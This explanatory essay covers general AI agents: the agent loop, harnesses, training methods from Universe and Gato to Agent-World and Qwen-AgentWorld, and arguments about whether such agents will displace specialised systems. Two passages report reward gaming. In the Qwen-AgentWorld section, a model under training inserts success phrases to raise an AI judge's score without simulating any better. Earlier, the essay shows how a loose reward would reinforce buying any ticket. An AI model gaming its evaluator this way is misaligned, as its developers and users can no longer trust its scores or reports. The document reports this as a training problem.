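# General agents: could one learned model act competently everywhere, and what would make it superintelligent?

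## What is a general agent, and what is claimed for it?

A general agent is a single learned model that can pursue goals in many environments without engineers rebuilding it for each one. An environment is anything the agent observes and acts on, such as a game, a web browser, a codebase or a room. By contrast, engineers design or train a specialised system for one task or a few closely related ones. Most general agents today are built on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

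For most of the history of artificial intelligence (AI), researchers built specialised systems. In an essay that Willison (2026) quotes, the writer Robin Sloan lists landmarks from the Mark I Perceptron of the 1950s to the Go program AlphaGo and the protein-structure model AlphaFold, each trained for a particular purpose. Sloan writes that language models broke this pattern and that "generality has been achieved". Even if that is true, people who speak of general agents often mean much more than one model with many uses.

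### The agent loop

An agent observes its environment, chooses an action, carries it out and observes the result, and it repeats this loop until it reaches the goal or stops.

Suppose someone asks an agent to book a return train from London to Edinburgh for under £120, leaving on Friday after work and coming back on Sunday. The agent receives the request with an image of the browser window and the text of the page. It types "Edinburgh" into the destination field, sets the dates and presses the search button. The cheapest train leaves at two in the afternoon, which is too early, so the agent selects the half past six. The total on the next page is £135, so it goes back, tries a train an hour later, finds a fare of £112 and stops at the payment page to ask for approval. Each step is easy, but the price appeared only after the agent had picked a train, so nobody could have written out the whole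 sequence beforehand, and a fixed script would have bought the wrong ticket or got stuck.

A consumer product can already do errands of this sort. In August 2026, Google's assistant Gemini Spark became able to act in the Chrome browser, using the user's logged-in accounts and saved passwords (Bonk, *Gemini Spark now has Chrome web-browsing capabilities*, 2026).

Some definitions require a little more than the loop. The graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) says an agent must also use feedback from the world to adapt its policy, the rule that determines what it does from what it observes. The train example meets that standard weakly. The second choice of train is better than the first because the £135 fare is still in the text the model works from. Next month the agent will start with no record of that fare unless other software has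 saved one.

### Language model, reinforcement learning and harness

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes a stretch of text as input and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). During training, the developer feeds it an enormous quantity of text and adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Formally, training minimises the sum of −log p(next token | text so far) over the whole collection. To write, the system draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Current models also take in pictures and produce computer code and commands, and van Duijn and colleagues use "LLM" loosely enough to cover all of that. This breadth matters for agents because a model can click a mouse by producing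 a short line of text that gives the screen position.

Predicting text gives a model no direct practice at reaching goals, so reinforcement learning provides that practice. The system tries actions, a reward signal scores the outcome, and training adjusts the weights to make actions that led to high reward more probable. The aim is a policy that maximises expected total reward, E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T], over the T steps of an attempt. For the train booking, a developer might give a reward of 1 if the right ticket is in the basket at the end and 0 otherwise, then run many thousands of attempts on practice websites. What the model learns depends heavily on how the developer defines the reward. If a confirmation page is enough to earn a reward of 1, buying any ticket will earn it, and training will make that behaviour more likely.

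Even a well-trained model only outputs text. To use a browser, it needs other software to perform each click, capture the new page and feed it back to the model. This software is called the harness, and van Duijn and colleagues describe an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) states that a raw model is not an agent and defines the harness as every piece of code, configuration and execution logic other than the model.

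The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) divides the harness into six working parts, and the train booking has a use for each:

- The observation interface turns the web page into an image and text for the model.
- The context manager decides how much of the earlier pages to keep in front of the model, which can take in only so much text at once.
- The control loop calls the model again after every action, and decides when to stop.
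- The action interface converts a line of output into a real click or keystroke.
- The state and artifact store keeps things that must outlast a single step, such as a draft itinerary.
- The verification and governance layer checks for errors and holds back the payment until the user agrees.

*SkVM* (2026), a paper on carrying written instructions from one agent to another, lists some differences among widely used harnesses such as Claude Code, OpenCode and OpenClaw. Some offer rich tools for handling files and searching the web, while others offer little beyond reading, writing and running commands. Some can run several sub-agents at once. The same instructions may therefore succeed in one harness and fail in another, even with the same model.

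A test of an agent measures the model and its harness together, and a better harness can raise the score without any change in the model. This makes it harder to credit an agent's generality to "one learned model". If engineers must write a new harness for every environment, part of the generality comes from the engineers. A model that can do most office work with only a browser and a command line better deserves to be called a general agent than one that needs weeks of custom software for each new job.

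### A chess engine and an assistant

Developers can make a system good at a task by optimising it for that task directly, or by training it on other things and relying on it to generalise, that is, to handle the new task using what it learned elsewhere.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is a clear case of direct optimisation. It learned chess by playing tens of millions of games against itself, with the result of each game as the reward, and became far stronger than any human player. Its input is a board position and its output is a move, so it had no way to do a task like booking a train. DeepMind used the same learning method for Go and the Japanese game shogi, but trained a separate network for each game. AlphaZero was a general method that produced three specialised systems, whereas a general agent needs one set of weights that works everywhere.

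OpenAI's "dots", announced on 29 September 2026, are present-day assistants of the other kind. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings, making travel arrangements, budgeting, debugging computer systems and writing software among their uses. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, looks up the shop's price-match policy and, with the user's approval, starts a refund request. OpenAI is unlikely to have trained a model on every shop's refund procedure. To handle a policy it has never seen, the model has to draw on what it learned from other documents and websites.

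The difference is one of degree. AlphaZero trained only against itself and then beat opponents with other styles of play, which is a limited form of generalisation. Assistants are trained extensively and directly on programming and other commercially valuable work, and experiments are needed to find out how far their competence extends beyond it. This matters because some kinds of work have too few examples to train on directly.

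Several companies now sell agents for general use. OpenAI described dots as "always-on agents built to handle everything" in *Introducing dots*, and they have been available worldwide to ChatGPT Plus subscribers since 2 December. Meta's agent Muse can shop, send emails and plan trips, as Bell reported in *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* (2026). Google introduced a Gemini agent for businesses on 8 October in its keynote *Gemini at Work 2026*. The agent works across Google Workspace, Slack and Microsoft 365, as Sood reported in *Google just gave Gemini a new role to fill at work* (2026), though at launch only enterprise customers in a private preview could use it. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex began as tools for programmers, but with access to files, a command line and the web, they can also do plenty of other work.

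### Three claims

The case for general agents combines three claims. The competence claim is that one model can act competently in many environments. The displacement claim is that such a model will replace specialised systems. The superintelligence claim is that developers can keep developing the same kind of model until it outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks.

Public statements shift between these claims. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). He left users to judge whether Astra met the definition, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If AGI means a system at about the level of a typical person on most cognitive tasks, his statement is a strong version of the competence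 claim. It does not bear directly on what happens to specialised software, or on whether such models can go far beyond people. Google's slogan for its Gemini agent, "a single universal agent for work", quoted in the headline of Hale's *Google reveals Gemini Agents* (2026), is closer to the displacement claim.

The competence claim can be true even if the displacement claim is false. Suppose a general assistant plays decent chess. A chess engine on an ordinary laptop would still beat it, at almost no cost per move, so the assistant should run the engine when a user wants the best move. If much of the economy's work resembles chess in this respect, general agents will increase the use of specialised systems. There are signs of this arrangement in current products. Sood notes that Google's universal agent can call on specialised sub-agents. OpenAI offers "specialist dots" to organisations. This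 evidence is ambiguous, though, because such a specialist may be the same general model with narrower instructions and permissions. In that case the specialisation is in the harness, and a general model has displaced a separately trained one.

General agents could displace specialized programs without being superintelligent. A company might replace its separate programs for travel booking, invoices and customer questions with one agent because a single system is cheaper to buy and maintain. The agent would only need to match a competent clerk at each job, and its abilities could then level off for decades.

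The superintelligence claim also does not depend on general agents displacing specialized systems. People who can do arithmetic use calculators, and a superintelligent agent might well keep using chess engines and weather models, or write better ones for itself. Evidence for one claim should therefore not automatically count as evidence for another. Tests in unfamiliar environments provide evidence about competence. Displacement depends largely on price and reliability, so it can vary by industry. The superintelligence claim concerns systems that do not yet exist, so the case for it has to rest on trends and on arguments about how learning works.

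### Generality, intelligence and agency

The word "capable" is similarly ambiguous, since it can refer to generality, intelligence or agency. *An Alternative Way to Forecast AGI* (2025), by the AI researcher Shashwat Goel, defines generality as being useful for as many tasks and fields as possible, intelligence as learning new skills from as few experiences as possible, and agency as planning and performing a long chain of actions.

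Goel uses "intelligence" more narrowly than ordinary speech does, where it covers all three. On Goel's definition AlphaZero has very little intelligence, however well it played, because it needed tens of millions of games to learn what a gifted child learns from a few thousand. A chatbot of 2023 had great generality but hardly any agency. It could answer questions on law, cookery or Latin grammar, one reply at a time, but could not act on any of them. A new employee has a tiny fraction of the chatbot's knowledge but can learn the firm's odd filing system in an afternoon.

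François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series of tests, wants to measure something close to Goel's intelligence. The abstract of his talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), calls for measuring how well systems infer rules, explore unfamiliar environments and acquire new skills efficiently. Chollet also believed at the time that large-scale pretraining, the text-prediction stage, had plateaued on "true generalization", meaning that broader knowledge was no longer making models much better at handling novelty. He was judging the models of 2025, and newer models need to be tested again.

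Goel expected general agents to arrive first and intelligence, in his sense, to come later and perhaps more slowly. In mid-2025 he already saw progress in reasoning, information seeking, tool use, work over horizons of up to a year, and multi-agent systems. He avoids the term "AGI" because some of its definitions may already be met and others are too vague to plan towards. He likes "superintelligence" even less, asking "super in what way, and to what?" People differ widely in ability, and computers already retrieve facts better than any person. Goel would rather track separate capabilities. The definition of superintelligence in the third claim addresses part of his complaint, since it specifies the comparison (large groups of experts) and the range (virtually all tasks).

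The three claims depend on these qualities in different proportions. Competence requires generality, some agency, and enough intelligence to cope with a few environments that were absent from training. Displacement depends more on agency, and small error rates matter for it. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the job, it will finish a 100-step task only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). At 99.9% per step, it will finish about 90% of the time. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, which is much of the value of observing after every action, but a business choosing between an agent and a dependable program will care about the mistakes that remain.

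For superintelligence, the scarce quality is likely to be intelligence in Goel's sense. When no expert can do a task yet, there are no expert examples to train on, so a system must learn from its own attempts. This is quick in chess, where a computer can play millions of games overnight. But a trial of a new drug takes years, so a system that needed even a thousand trials to learn drug development would take impractically long.

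## How is one model trained to act in many environments?

Developers usually make a general agent in five steps. They pretrain a network on text and images, convert observations and actions into a common format, train the network to imitate recordings of competent behaviour, improve it with reinforcement learning in many environments, and run it in a harness with tools and memory. An early attempt at a general computer-using agent relied almost entirely on reinforcement learning, and its failure helps explain the other steps.

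### Universe and the problem of sparse reward

On 5 December 2016 OpenAI released Universe, software that let an agent see a computer's screen and operate a virtual keyboard and mouse. In *Universe* (2016), OpenAI said developers could use it to train a single agent "on any task a human can complete with a computer". It launched with about a thousand environments (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk's OpenAI unveils new virtual playground to train computers*). OpenAI hoped for an agent that could use its experience there to "quickly master unfamiliar, difficult environments" (quoted in Dice, *Taking A.I. to School with OpenAI*, 2016). In *Issue 19* of the newsletter Import AI, Clark (2016), who worked at OpenAI, saw the company's effort on Universe as a sign that environments and computation were replacing fixed datasets as AI's strategic battleground.

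No such agent came out of Universe. Karpathy, who had worked on a web-browsing agent for the project, said years later in Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that it came "way too early". An agent that starts with random clicks and keystrokes almost never earns a reward, and without rewards, training has no basis for favoring one action over another. If a booking takes ten correct clicks in a row and each page offers fifty things to click, random clicking would succeed about once in 10¹⁷ attempts.

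Karpathy believes the missing ingredient was a network that already had useful internal representations of what was on the screen. Developers now start with a language model, which provides those representations, and then train it to use a computer. He also thinks the field's focus on games in those years was a misstep, because he could not see how games would lead to an agent that does an accountant's work.

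### What pretraining supplies

Karpathy says pretraining gives a network both knowledge and general procedures for completing patterns, such as in-context learning, the ability to adapt to examples in the current text without any change to the weights. Both the knowledge and the procedures make rewards less sparse. A model that has read about timetables and web forms will probably put a date in the date field on its first attempt, so some early attempts succeed and reinforcement learning can build on them.

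But he also thinks agents are weak at going beyond what exists on the internet, and he suspects that they rely too heavily on remembered facts. He would like to remove much of this knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" of problem-solving procedures. His proposal is a conjecture, and the same knowledge makes a model's first attempt at an unfamiliar website plausible.

The internet data used for pretraining contains many descriptions of people doing things, but far fewer complete records of what someone saw, what they did and what they saw next. Developers have to collect these records separately and convert them into a form the network can read.

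### Gato and the common format

Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, did this on a large scale at DeepMind. They trained one network, Gato, on 604 tasks that included Atari games, simulated robots, a real robot arm, image captions and conversation. Software represents a language model's tokens as whole numbers, so the team turned almost everything into numbers:

- Each of 32,000 word pieces got a number from 0 to 31,999.
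- Button presses became whole numbers from 0 to 1,023.
- For continuous quantities, such as the twisting force at a robot's joint, the team squeezed the value into the range from −1 to 1, divided that range into 1,024 equal bins, and numbered the bins from 32,000 to 33,023. A force of zero falls in the middle, at about 32,512.
- Images were the exception. The team cut them into squares of 16 × 16 pixels, and a small network converted each square directly into the kind of vector that the main network uses internally.

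A recording then becomes one long sequence: observation, separator, action, next observation and so on. Gato learned by predicting the next token, as a language model does, with the training loss

L = −Σ mₗ log p(sₗ | s₁, …, sₗ₋₁)

where sₗ is the token at position l, and mₗ is 1 if that token is text or an action and 0 otherwise. Gato therefore practised choosing actions but did not practise predicting what the environment would do in response. To run it, software converted each action token back into a button press or a force. Many tasks look alike at the start, so the team normally began a run with part of a successful demonstration to indicate which task to do.

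A common format makes joint training possible, but it does not ensure that training on one task improves performance on others. Gato could also take in only 1,024 tokens at a time, too few for an informative demonstration of a new task. It could not learn a new task from examples in its input, so the team had to adjust its weights for each one.

### What imitation supplies, and where it stops

Gato learned control purely by imitation, so it needed specialised agents to learn from. DeepMind first trained these agents by reinforcement learning and recorded their episodes, and found it effective to keep only episodes that scored at least 80% of the specialist's best sustained level.

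On a scale where random behaviour scores 0% and the specialist scores 100%, Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. It reached the level of an average human on 23 Atari games, while a network of the same design and size trained only on 51 Atari games beat the average human on 44. At this size, training on many kinds of task lowered performance on Atari. DeepMind had kept Gato to about 1.2 billion weights so that it could control a robot in real time. Larger networks did better in the team's comparison of three sizes, so part of the gap may come from training a small network on too many tasks.

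The team also tested transfer, which is improvement on one task from training on another. It kept four tasks out of pretraining, then trained a smaller version of Gato on a limited number of demonstrations of each. For a pole-balancing task and a robot assembly task, pretraining on all the data gave the best results. Pretraining on text and images alone did not help with pole-balancing and made assembly worse, which is called negative transfer. For collecting apples in a 3D maze, data from similar mazes was enough, and data from the other environments added no visible benefit. For Atari boxing, a network with no pretraining seemed to do best, perhaps because the game looks so unlike everything else in the data.

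Earlier training did help Gato learn a close variation of a familiar task. Its robot data showed only red blocks being stacked on blue ones. After training on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, Gato succeeded 60% of the time, while a network trained from scratch to imitate the same demonstrations succeeded 0.5% of the time.

An agent trained by imitation sees few examples of recovering from mistakes, because competent demonstrators seldom make them. A bigger network does not fix this. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) studied an agent that, unlike Gato, began as a large pretrained model, and found that after the imitation stage it was capable but lacked diverse data and was rarely robust to mistakes. If an imitator opens the wrong month in a calendar, it may have seen no similar recording, and a poor guess then takes it further from the situations it was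 trained on. Reinforcement learning lets the agent practice in the situations that its own mistakes create.

### XLand: choosing tasks of the right difficulty

A year before Gato, DeepMind had tried reinforcement learning over a huge range of tasks with no recordings of human play. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, a family of simulated 3D worlds with ramps, platforms and coloured objects. Software composed each goal from simple relations such as near, on, holding and seeing, joined by "and", "or" and "not". A goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The agent earned a reward of 1 at every moment its goal was satisfied and 0 otherwise, so software could both generate the tasks and score them. According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each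 agent in the final generation took 200 billion steps across 3.4 million tasks.

Most randomly generated tasks are useless for training because they are far too easy or far too hard, so the team ran the current agent and a random player ten times each on every candidate task. It kept a task only if the agent rarely scored high but usually beat the random player, and the random player did badly, which ruled out luck. As the agent improved, harder tasks passed this filter. In an experiment that removed parts of the method one after another, removing the filter cut performance by about 65%. An agent that lacked both the filter and a related technique for encouraging exploration learned nothing useful early in training.

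The final agent earned at least some reward in every held-out task that a person could complete, including hide and seek and capture the flag. That is a low bar, but the agent's median score was also higher than that of the comparison players. A more serious limit is that the held-out games used the same controls, physics, three object colours and four object shapes as the training games. The training games also included goals such as seeing the other player, which is half of hide and seek. Stooke and colleagues had therefore shown that the agent could generalise to new combinations of familiar parts.

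XLand solved the problem of sparse reward without pretraining, but only in a world where a formula could create and score millions of tasks. Office work has no such formula, and the XLand agent could not read a web page. Later systems, including DeepMind's game-playing agent SIMA 2, start from a pretrained language model.

### Agent-World: manufacturing environments

By 2026 developers were using language models to make environments for training other language models. *Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), from Renmin University of China and ByteDance, produced 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools. Each environment is a database with tools that read or change it, such as a shop's order records with a tool for cancelling an order.

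The team took its themes from product specifications, tool documentation and descriptions of real services that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to outside software. For each theme, one agent searched the web for real data and organised it into files. A second agent wrote the tools as Python programs, with tests for each. The team kept any tool that ran and passed more than half of its tests, so some faulty tools probably remain.

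It then trained two small versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 model, with 8 billion and 14 billion weights. Each first learned to imitate 40,000 recordings from a stronger ByteDance model, then trained by reinforcement learning on 5,000 tasks.

### One task through the training loop

In one example task from the paper's appendix, a customer wants to return several recent purchases to a shop, and the agent has 17 tools.

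The team builds tasks of this type starting from the solution. A language model rates how strongly each tool depends on the others, and software takes a random walk from tool to tool, favouring strong links. A walk might go from finding the customer's ID to opening the account, reading an order and submitting a return, because each tool needs the output of the one before. The software runs the sequence and records the results. A language model then writes a request that this sequence would satisfy, without naming the tools, and a list of success criteria. Finally, an agent tries the task five times, and the team keeps the task only if at least two attempts reach a consistent answer.

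During training, the model makes eight separate attempts. In the successful attempt shown in the appendix, it finds the customer by name and postcode, opens the account and looks at four orders. One has been delivered and is eligible for return. The model asks the customer which items to send back and where the refund should go, then submits the return, and the order's status in the database changes to "return requested".

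A second language model checks each attempt against four criteria. The items must belong to a delivered order, the refund must use the method the customer confirmed, the status must have changed, and the items must be exactly the ones the customer chose. The reward is 1 if the attempt meets all four and 0 otherwise. For the paper's other type of task, a program inspects the answer or the database instead.

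The update uses a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares the eight attempts with one another:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose three of the eight attempts succeed. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each success has an advantage of about +1.29 and each failure about −0.77. Training makes the model's outputs in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. To keep learning stable, the method removes the incentive for further change once a token's probability has risen by 28% or fallen by 20% in an update. Each training step covers 32 tasks, or 256 attempts.

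If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Universe had this problem on a larger scale. The model also learns nothing if all eight attempts succeed. The five trial runs make it less likely that all eight will fail, because they remove tasks that no agent can solve. Each attempt also gets only one score, so if the agent checks an irrelevant order while successfully processing a return, training reinforces that unnecessary step too. Only comparison over many attempts can eliminate it.

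The team then tested the trained model in a sample of environments, had another agent read the failures, generated new tasks aimed at the weaknesses, and trained the model again on those tasks. Two rounds of this raised the larger model's score on the database tasks in MCPMark, which tests agents on real MCP services, from 29.5% to 38.1%. Most of the gain came in the first round.

### What the manufactured environments achieved

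Dong and colleagues evaluated the models on 23 benchmarks and found broad gains over the original Qwen3. On four groups of tool-use tasks, the average score rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with all of them. The score rose more slowly after about 500 environments, which suggests that later ones mostly repeated kinds of interaction already covered. The 18.4% starting score matches that of plain Qwen3, so the total gain seems to include whatever the model learned by imitating the stronger ByteDance system.

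The abstract states that the trained models consistently outperform strong proprietary models, but the paper's results contradict this. On MCPMark, the larger model scored 13.3%, against 53.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The experiments are good evidence that manufactured environments can improve small models, but they don't show how much such environments would improve a frontier model.

### Qwen-AgentWorld: a language model as the environment

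Agent-World's tools run real code. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, instead trained a language model to stand in for the environment. It receives a description of the environment, the history so far and the agent's latest action, and it writes what the environment would return. In symbols, it computes

ôₜ₊₁ = f(c, o≤ₜ, a≤ₜ)

where c is the description, o stands for observations, a for actions, and ô is the predicted observation. A system that predicts an environment's response to actions is called a world model. This one covers seven kinds of environment: MCP tools, web search, the command line, software projects, Android phones, websites and desktop computers. For the last three it predicts a textual description of the screen. Gato's training loss counted actions and ignored the environment's responses, while this model trains on the responses.

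The team trained the model on more than ten million recorded interactions and on specialist texts in subjects such as law and medicine, then trained it to reason before predicting. Finally, it applied reinforcement learning, using a language model to judge the predictions, with some automatic checks. The model being trained began to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised the judge's score without making the simulation more accurate. The team countered this with the automatic checks and stricter rules for the judge.

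The simulation was still far from perfect after training. The larger version scored 58.7 out of 100 on a test built from real interactions, barely above GPT-5.4's 58.3, and only 37.8 on web search. Whether such a simulator is good enough depends on what an agent learns inside it.

At first, agents learned little from practicing in a simulation of MCP tools. An agent's score on Tool Decathlon, a test of multi-step work across 32 applications, fell slightly after this practice, from 32.4% to 31.5%. Researchers then gave the simulator instructions for each task, including errors to inject and results to withhold, and the score rose to 36.1%.

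For web search, the team avoided the simulator's unreliable facts by building 1,000 fictional settings, such as the smartphone market of 2029, each with a database of several hundred consistent facts. An agent could not answer from memory, so it had to search. After training in these settings, an agent reached 50.3% on WideSearch, a test of gathering tables of facts from the real web, compared with 45.6% for an agent trained with a live search engine for the same number of steps.

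The simulated search engine's advantage over the real one may come from harder practice. The team told the simulator to keep full answers out of its search summaries, and the agent learned to open more pages, about 4 per task instead of 2.5. With the live engine, the number fell to 1.5 because real summaries often contained enough information. A developer could get the same effect by filtering a live engine's summaries, so the result does not mean that a simulated engine is better than a real one.

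The team also trained an agent's own model to predict how environments respond, then tested it on agent tasks with no further training. Scores rose on all seven benchmarks. In one command-line task, a mail server kept rejecting an address. Before the training, the model wrongly predicted that changing the delivery route would fix this, and it ran out of time. Afterwards, it correctly predicted that the server would reject the address before checking the route, and it changed the right list.

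### Which tests were outside training?

A benchmark can be absent from the training data and still closely resemble it. The distance varies widely across these experiments:

| Test | Training | Score before → after | Relation to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, retail | Manufactured environments, 8-billion-weight model (Dong and colleagues) | 34.0% → 72.8% | Very close: customer service with a shop database |
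| MCPMark | The same | 2.4% → 8.9% | Close: training themes came partly from real MCP services |
| Claw-Eval | The same | 25.6% → 30.5% | Further: assistant work, with no training for this test |
| Claw-Eval | Practice in 4,000 simulated assistant environments (Qwen Team) | 65.4 → 69.7 | New to the simulator, but the agent practised this kind of task |
| WideSearch | Practice in fictional worlds (Qwen Team) | 34.0% → 50.3% | New questions and the real web, but the same kind of work |
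| BFCL v4 | Predicting environments only (Qwen Team) | 62.3% → 71.3% | New test, but training included similar tool calls |
| Claw-Eval | Predicting environments only (Qwen Team) | 53.6 → 64.9 | Outside training: no data from this family of tasks |

The model gained the most on τ²-Bench, but this result is the weakest evidence of generality. The shop-return task's tools share names with tools in the retail section of τ-Bench, the benchmark's predecessor, and the main text of *Agent-World* describes no check for overlap. The model gained only about five points on Claw-Eval, which tests everyday assistant work.

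The last of the seven rows is the best evidence. The model had practised predicting single responses from an environment, yet it improved at long tasks from a family that was not in the training data. However, these assistant tasks consist largely of handling files, email, code and web pages, and the training covered most of those. Like XLand's agents, the model had to recombine familiar parts rather than work out the rules of an environment unlike any it had met.

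### The harness as working memory

Training ends with a fixed set of weights, and the harness supplies whatever the weights lack. Karpathy compares knowledge in the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the text in the model's current input to working memory. Patel estimates that the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits per token of its training text, but holds about 320 kilobytes of internal state per token of its current input. An agent will therefore handle a refund policy more reliably if the harness includes the policy in its input than if it must recall one from training.

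This works only if the input has enough room. Gato had room for 1,024 tokens, while Agent-World's training allowed attempts of up to 80,000 and the Qwen Team ran its agent tests with up to 256,000. With more room, a harness can describe unfamiliar tools in the input, so developers don't have to train the model on every tool in advance. But these descriptions take up a lot of space. The MCP examples in the Qwen Team's test average 59,300 tokens, largely because each contains full definitions of the available tools.

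Reading a definition also doesn't replace practice, as the failed attempts in any training run show. A harness can save notes from one job for the next, but the weights stay the same, so lasting learning after release requires more than these notes.

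## Why might one general agent replace specialised ones?

General agents may displace many specialised systems for four reasons: some jobs have too little data to train a specialised system, many tasks share skills, computation is getting cheaper, and some tasks can't be foreseen. General models have overtaken specialised ones in finance, programming and mathematics, though these cases support some of the reasons better than others. However, training one model in thousands of environments is expensive, and a firm that only wants its invoices processed could buy a much smaller system built for that.

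### Jobs with too little data

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argued in 2020 that some jobs give too little feedback for anyone to train a system on them directly. His main example was running a company:

1. Direct training needs a huge number of scored attempts. Reinforcement learning often takes billions of steps even on much simpler tasks.
2. Running a company cannot supply them. There are few chief executives to learn from, and their decisions depend on the industry, the firm's culture, its competitors, governments, and how all of these will change over decades. Nobody can simulate that much of the world.
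3. People do the job well by reusing skills they acquired elsewhere, so it is possible to do it well without all those attempts.
4. Therefore, the first AI systems to run companies well will probably get there by generalising from other tasks that have plenty of data.

In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (Filan, 2022), Ngo argues that a system can get by on memorised rules of thumb in a narrow domain, but has to "get more out of less" when it has little data or must act in many environments or over a long time horizon.

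The third premise is clearly true of people. Jeff Bezos, for example, had never founded a company before Amazon. But he had a human brain and years of work experience, so his success is only weak evidence that a neural network trained on other tasks will acquire the same ability.

The second premise looks weaker now than it did in 2020, because developers use language models to create environments, including fictional markets. They could build a simulated company the same way. But its customers and rivals would behave as the simulator predicted, so an agent that ran the company for a thousand simulated years would partly learn the simulator's mistakes. Ngo allowed that an enormous effort might eventually train a chief executive directly, but he expected generalisation to produce one first.

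Even if all the premises hold, they cover how a system would acquire the ability but not how many systems there would be. A developer could train a model broadly and then tune one version only for executives. That version would rely on generalisation but still be a specialised product.

Ngo made an exception for jobs with plentiful data, where he thought specialised training would achieve a lot. He was confident that it would produce superhuman self-driving cars before general agents did, and he thought it might automate most of the tasks in medicine, law and mathematics.

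### Skills that many tasks share

Booking a train, settling an invoice and fixing a program all require an agent to read instructions, plan several steps and know what causes what. If a model can learn these skills once and use them everywhere, the developer pays for them once. Suppose the shared skills cost S to learn and the details of task i cost cᵢ. Then:

N specialists trained from scratch cost N·S + Σcᵢ

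one general model costs S + Σcᵢ

Training one general model instead of N specialists saves (N − 1)·S, where S is the cost of the skills the tasks share. If the shared skills cost £10 million and the details of each task cost £1 million, twenty specialists cost £220 million and one general model for all twenty tasks costs £30 million.

This assumes that training on one task does not harm performance on another. Gato, DeepMind's network for 604 tasks, reached human level on fewer Atari games than a network of the same size trained on Atari alone. Joint training is better only if its benefits outweigh this kind of interference.

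A more basic problem is that developers don't have to train specialists from scratch. They can pretrain one network, copy it twenty times and tune each copy for a different task. The total is again S + Σcᵢ. Shared skills are therefore a good reason to share pretraining, but a much weaker reason to build a single agent.

A single agent has a clearer advantage when one job mixes several tasks. Ngo told Filan that developers get good results by adjusting a whole system in response to one feedback signal, because this shapes all its parts to work together. He expected one system trained this way to be much more efficient than a combination of many different systems. This could matter for arranging a business trip, which involves email, a calendar, fare rules and an expense claim. The argument is not a reason to combine systems that do unrelated tasks, such as playing chess and processing invoices.

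### Sutton's bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that 70 years of AI research show general methods eventually outperforming, by a large margin, systems that rely on researchers' own knowledge of a subject. In his view, researchers build in that knowledge because they usually plan as if the cost of computation were fixed, when it keeps falling exponentially. This helps in the short run, but general methods improve more as computation grows.

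Computer chess is one of Sutton's examples. Many researchers had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed when a machine that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

A general method can start far behind a hand-built system and still overtake it. Suppose the hand-built system leads by 30 points on some test and gains 2 points with each doubling of computation, while the general method gains 5. The lead shrinks by 3 points per doubling, so it disappears after ten doublings, or at about a thousand times the original computation. The result depends on the two rates of improvement and on whether they last.

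But a general method can produce a specialised agent. The machine that beat Kasparov used special hardware and software and only played chess. Like AlphaZero, it fits Sutton's lesson but was still a specialised system. His lesson supports building a single agent for everything only if extra computation does more good when used on many tasks together than on one.

Ngo was also unsure how far the lesson goes. In the interview with Filan, he gave the counterexample of Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure for trying out possible sequences of moves before choosing one. It is very useful and would be hard for a network to learn, so he saw no reason to leave it out of a system that could use it.

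### Tasks that nobody listed

A developer can build a specialised agent only after someone has described the task, and new tasks turn up all the time. For example, a supplier redesigns its website, a government changes a tax form, or a manager wants two old spreadsheets compared before a meeting. A general agent can try these tasks straight away, and it competes with people because no specialised software exists for them yet.

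How much work is like this depends on how often each task recurs. If a specialist costs £50,000 to build and saves £2 per use, it pays for itself only after 25,000 uses. Many office tasks will never recur that often. For those that do, the general agent's advantage lasts until the specialist is ready, and the agent might write the specialised program itself.

The argument therefore supports using general agents for rare tasks and first attempts at new ones, but not for routine work such as payroll. It also holds only if general agents are competent at tasks unlike those in their training.

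### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg introduced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion weights trained on a mixture of financial and general text. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared the scores Bloomberg had reported for it with those of OpenAI's general model GPT-4 and of small models that other researchers had trained for one task each. GPT-4 received instructions and, on most tasks, a few worked examples, but no extra training.

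| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the mood of financial news | 86 | 51 | 84 |
| Judging opinions about particular companies or topics (FiQA) | 88.1 | 75.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying headlines about commodities | 86.0 | 82.2 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 56.7 | 60.8 | 82.7 |
| Identifying how two named things are related | 46.9 | no score | 56.3 |
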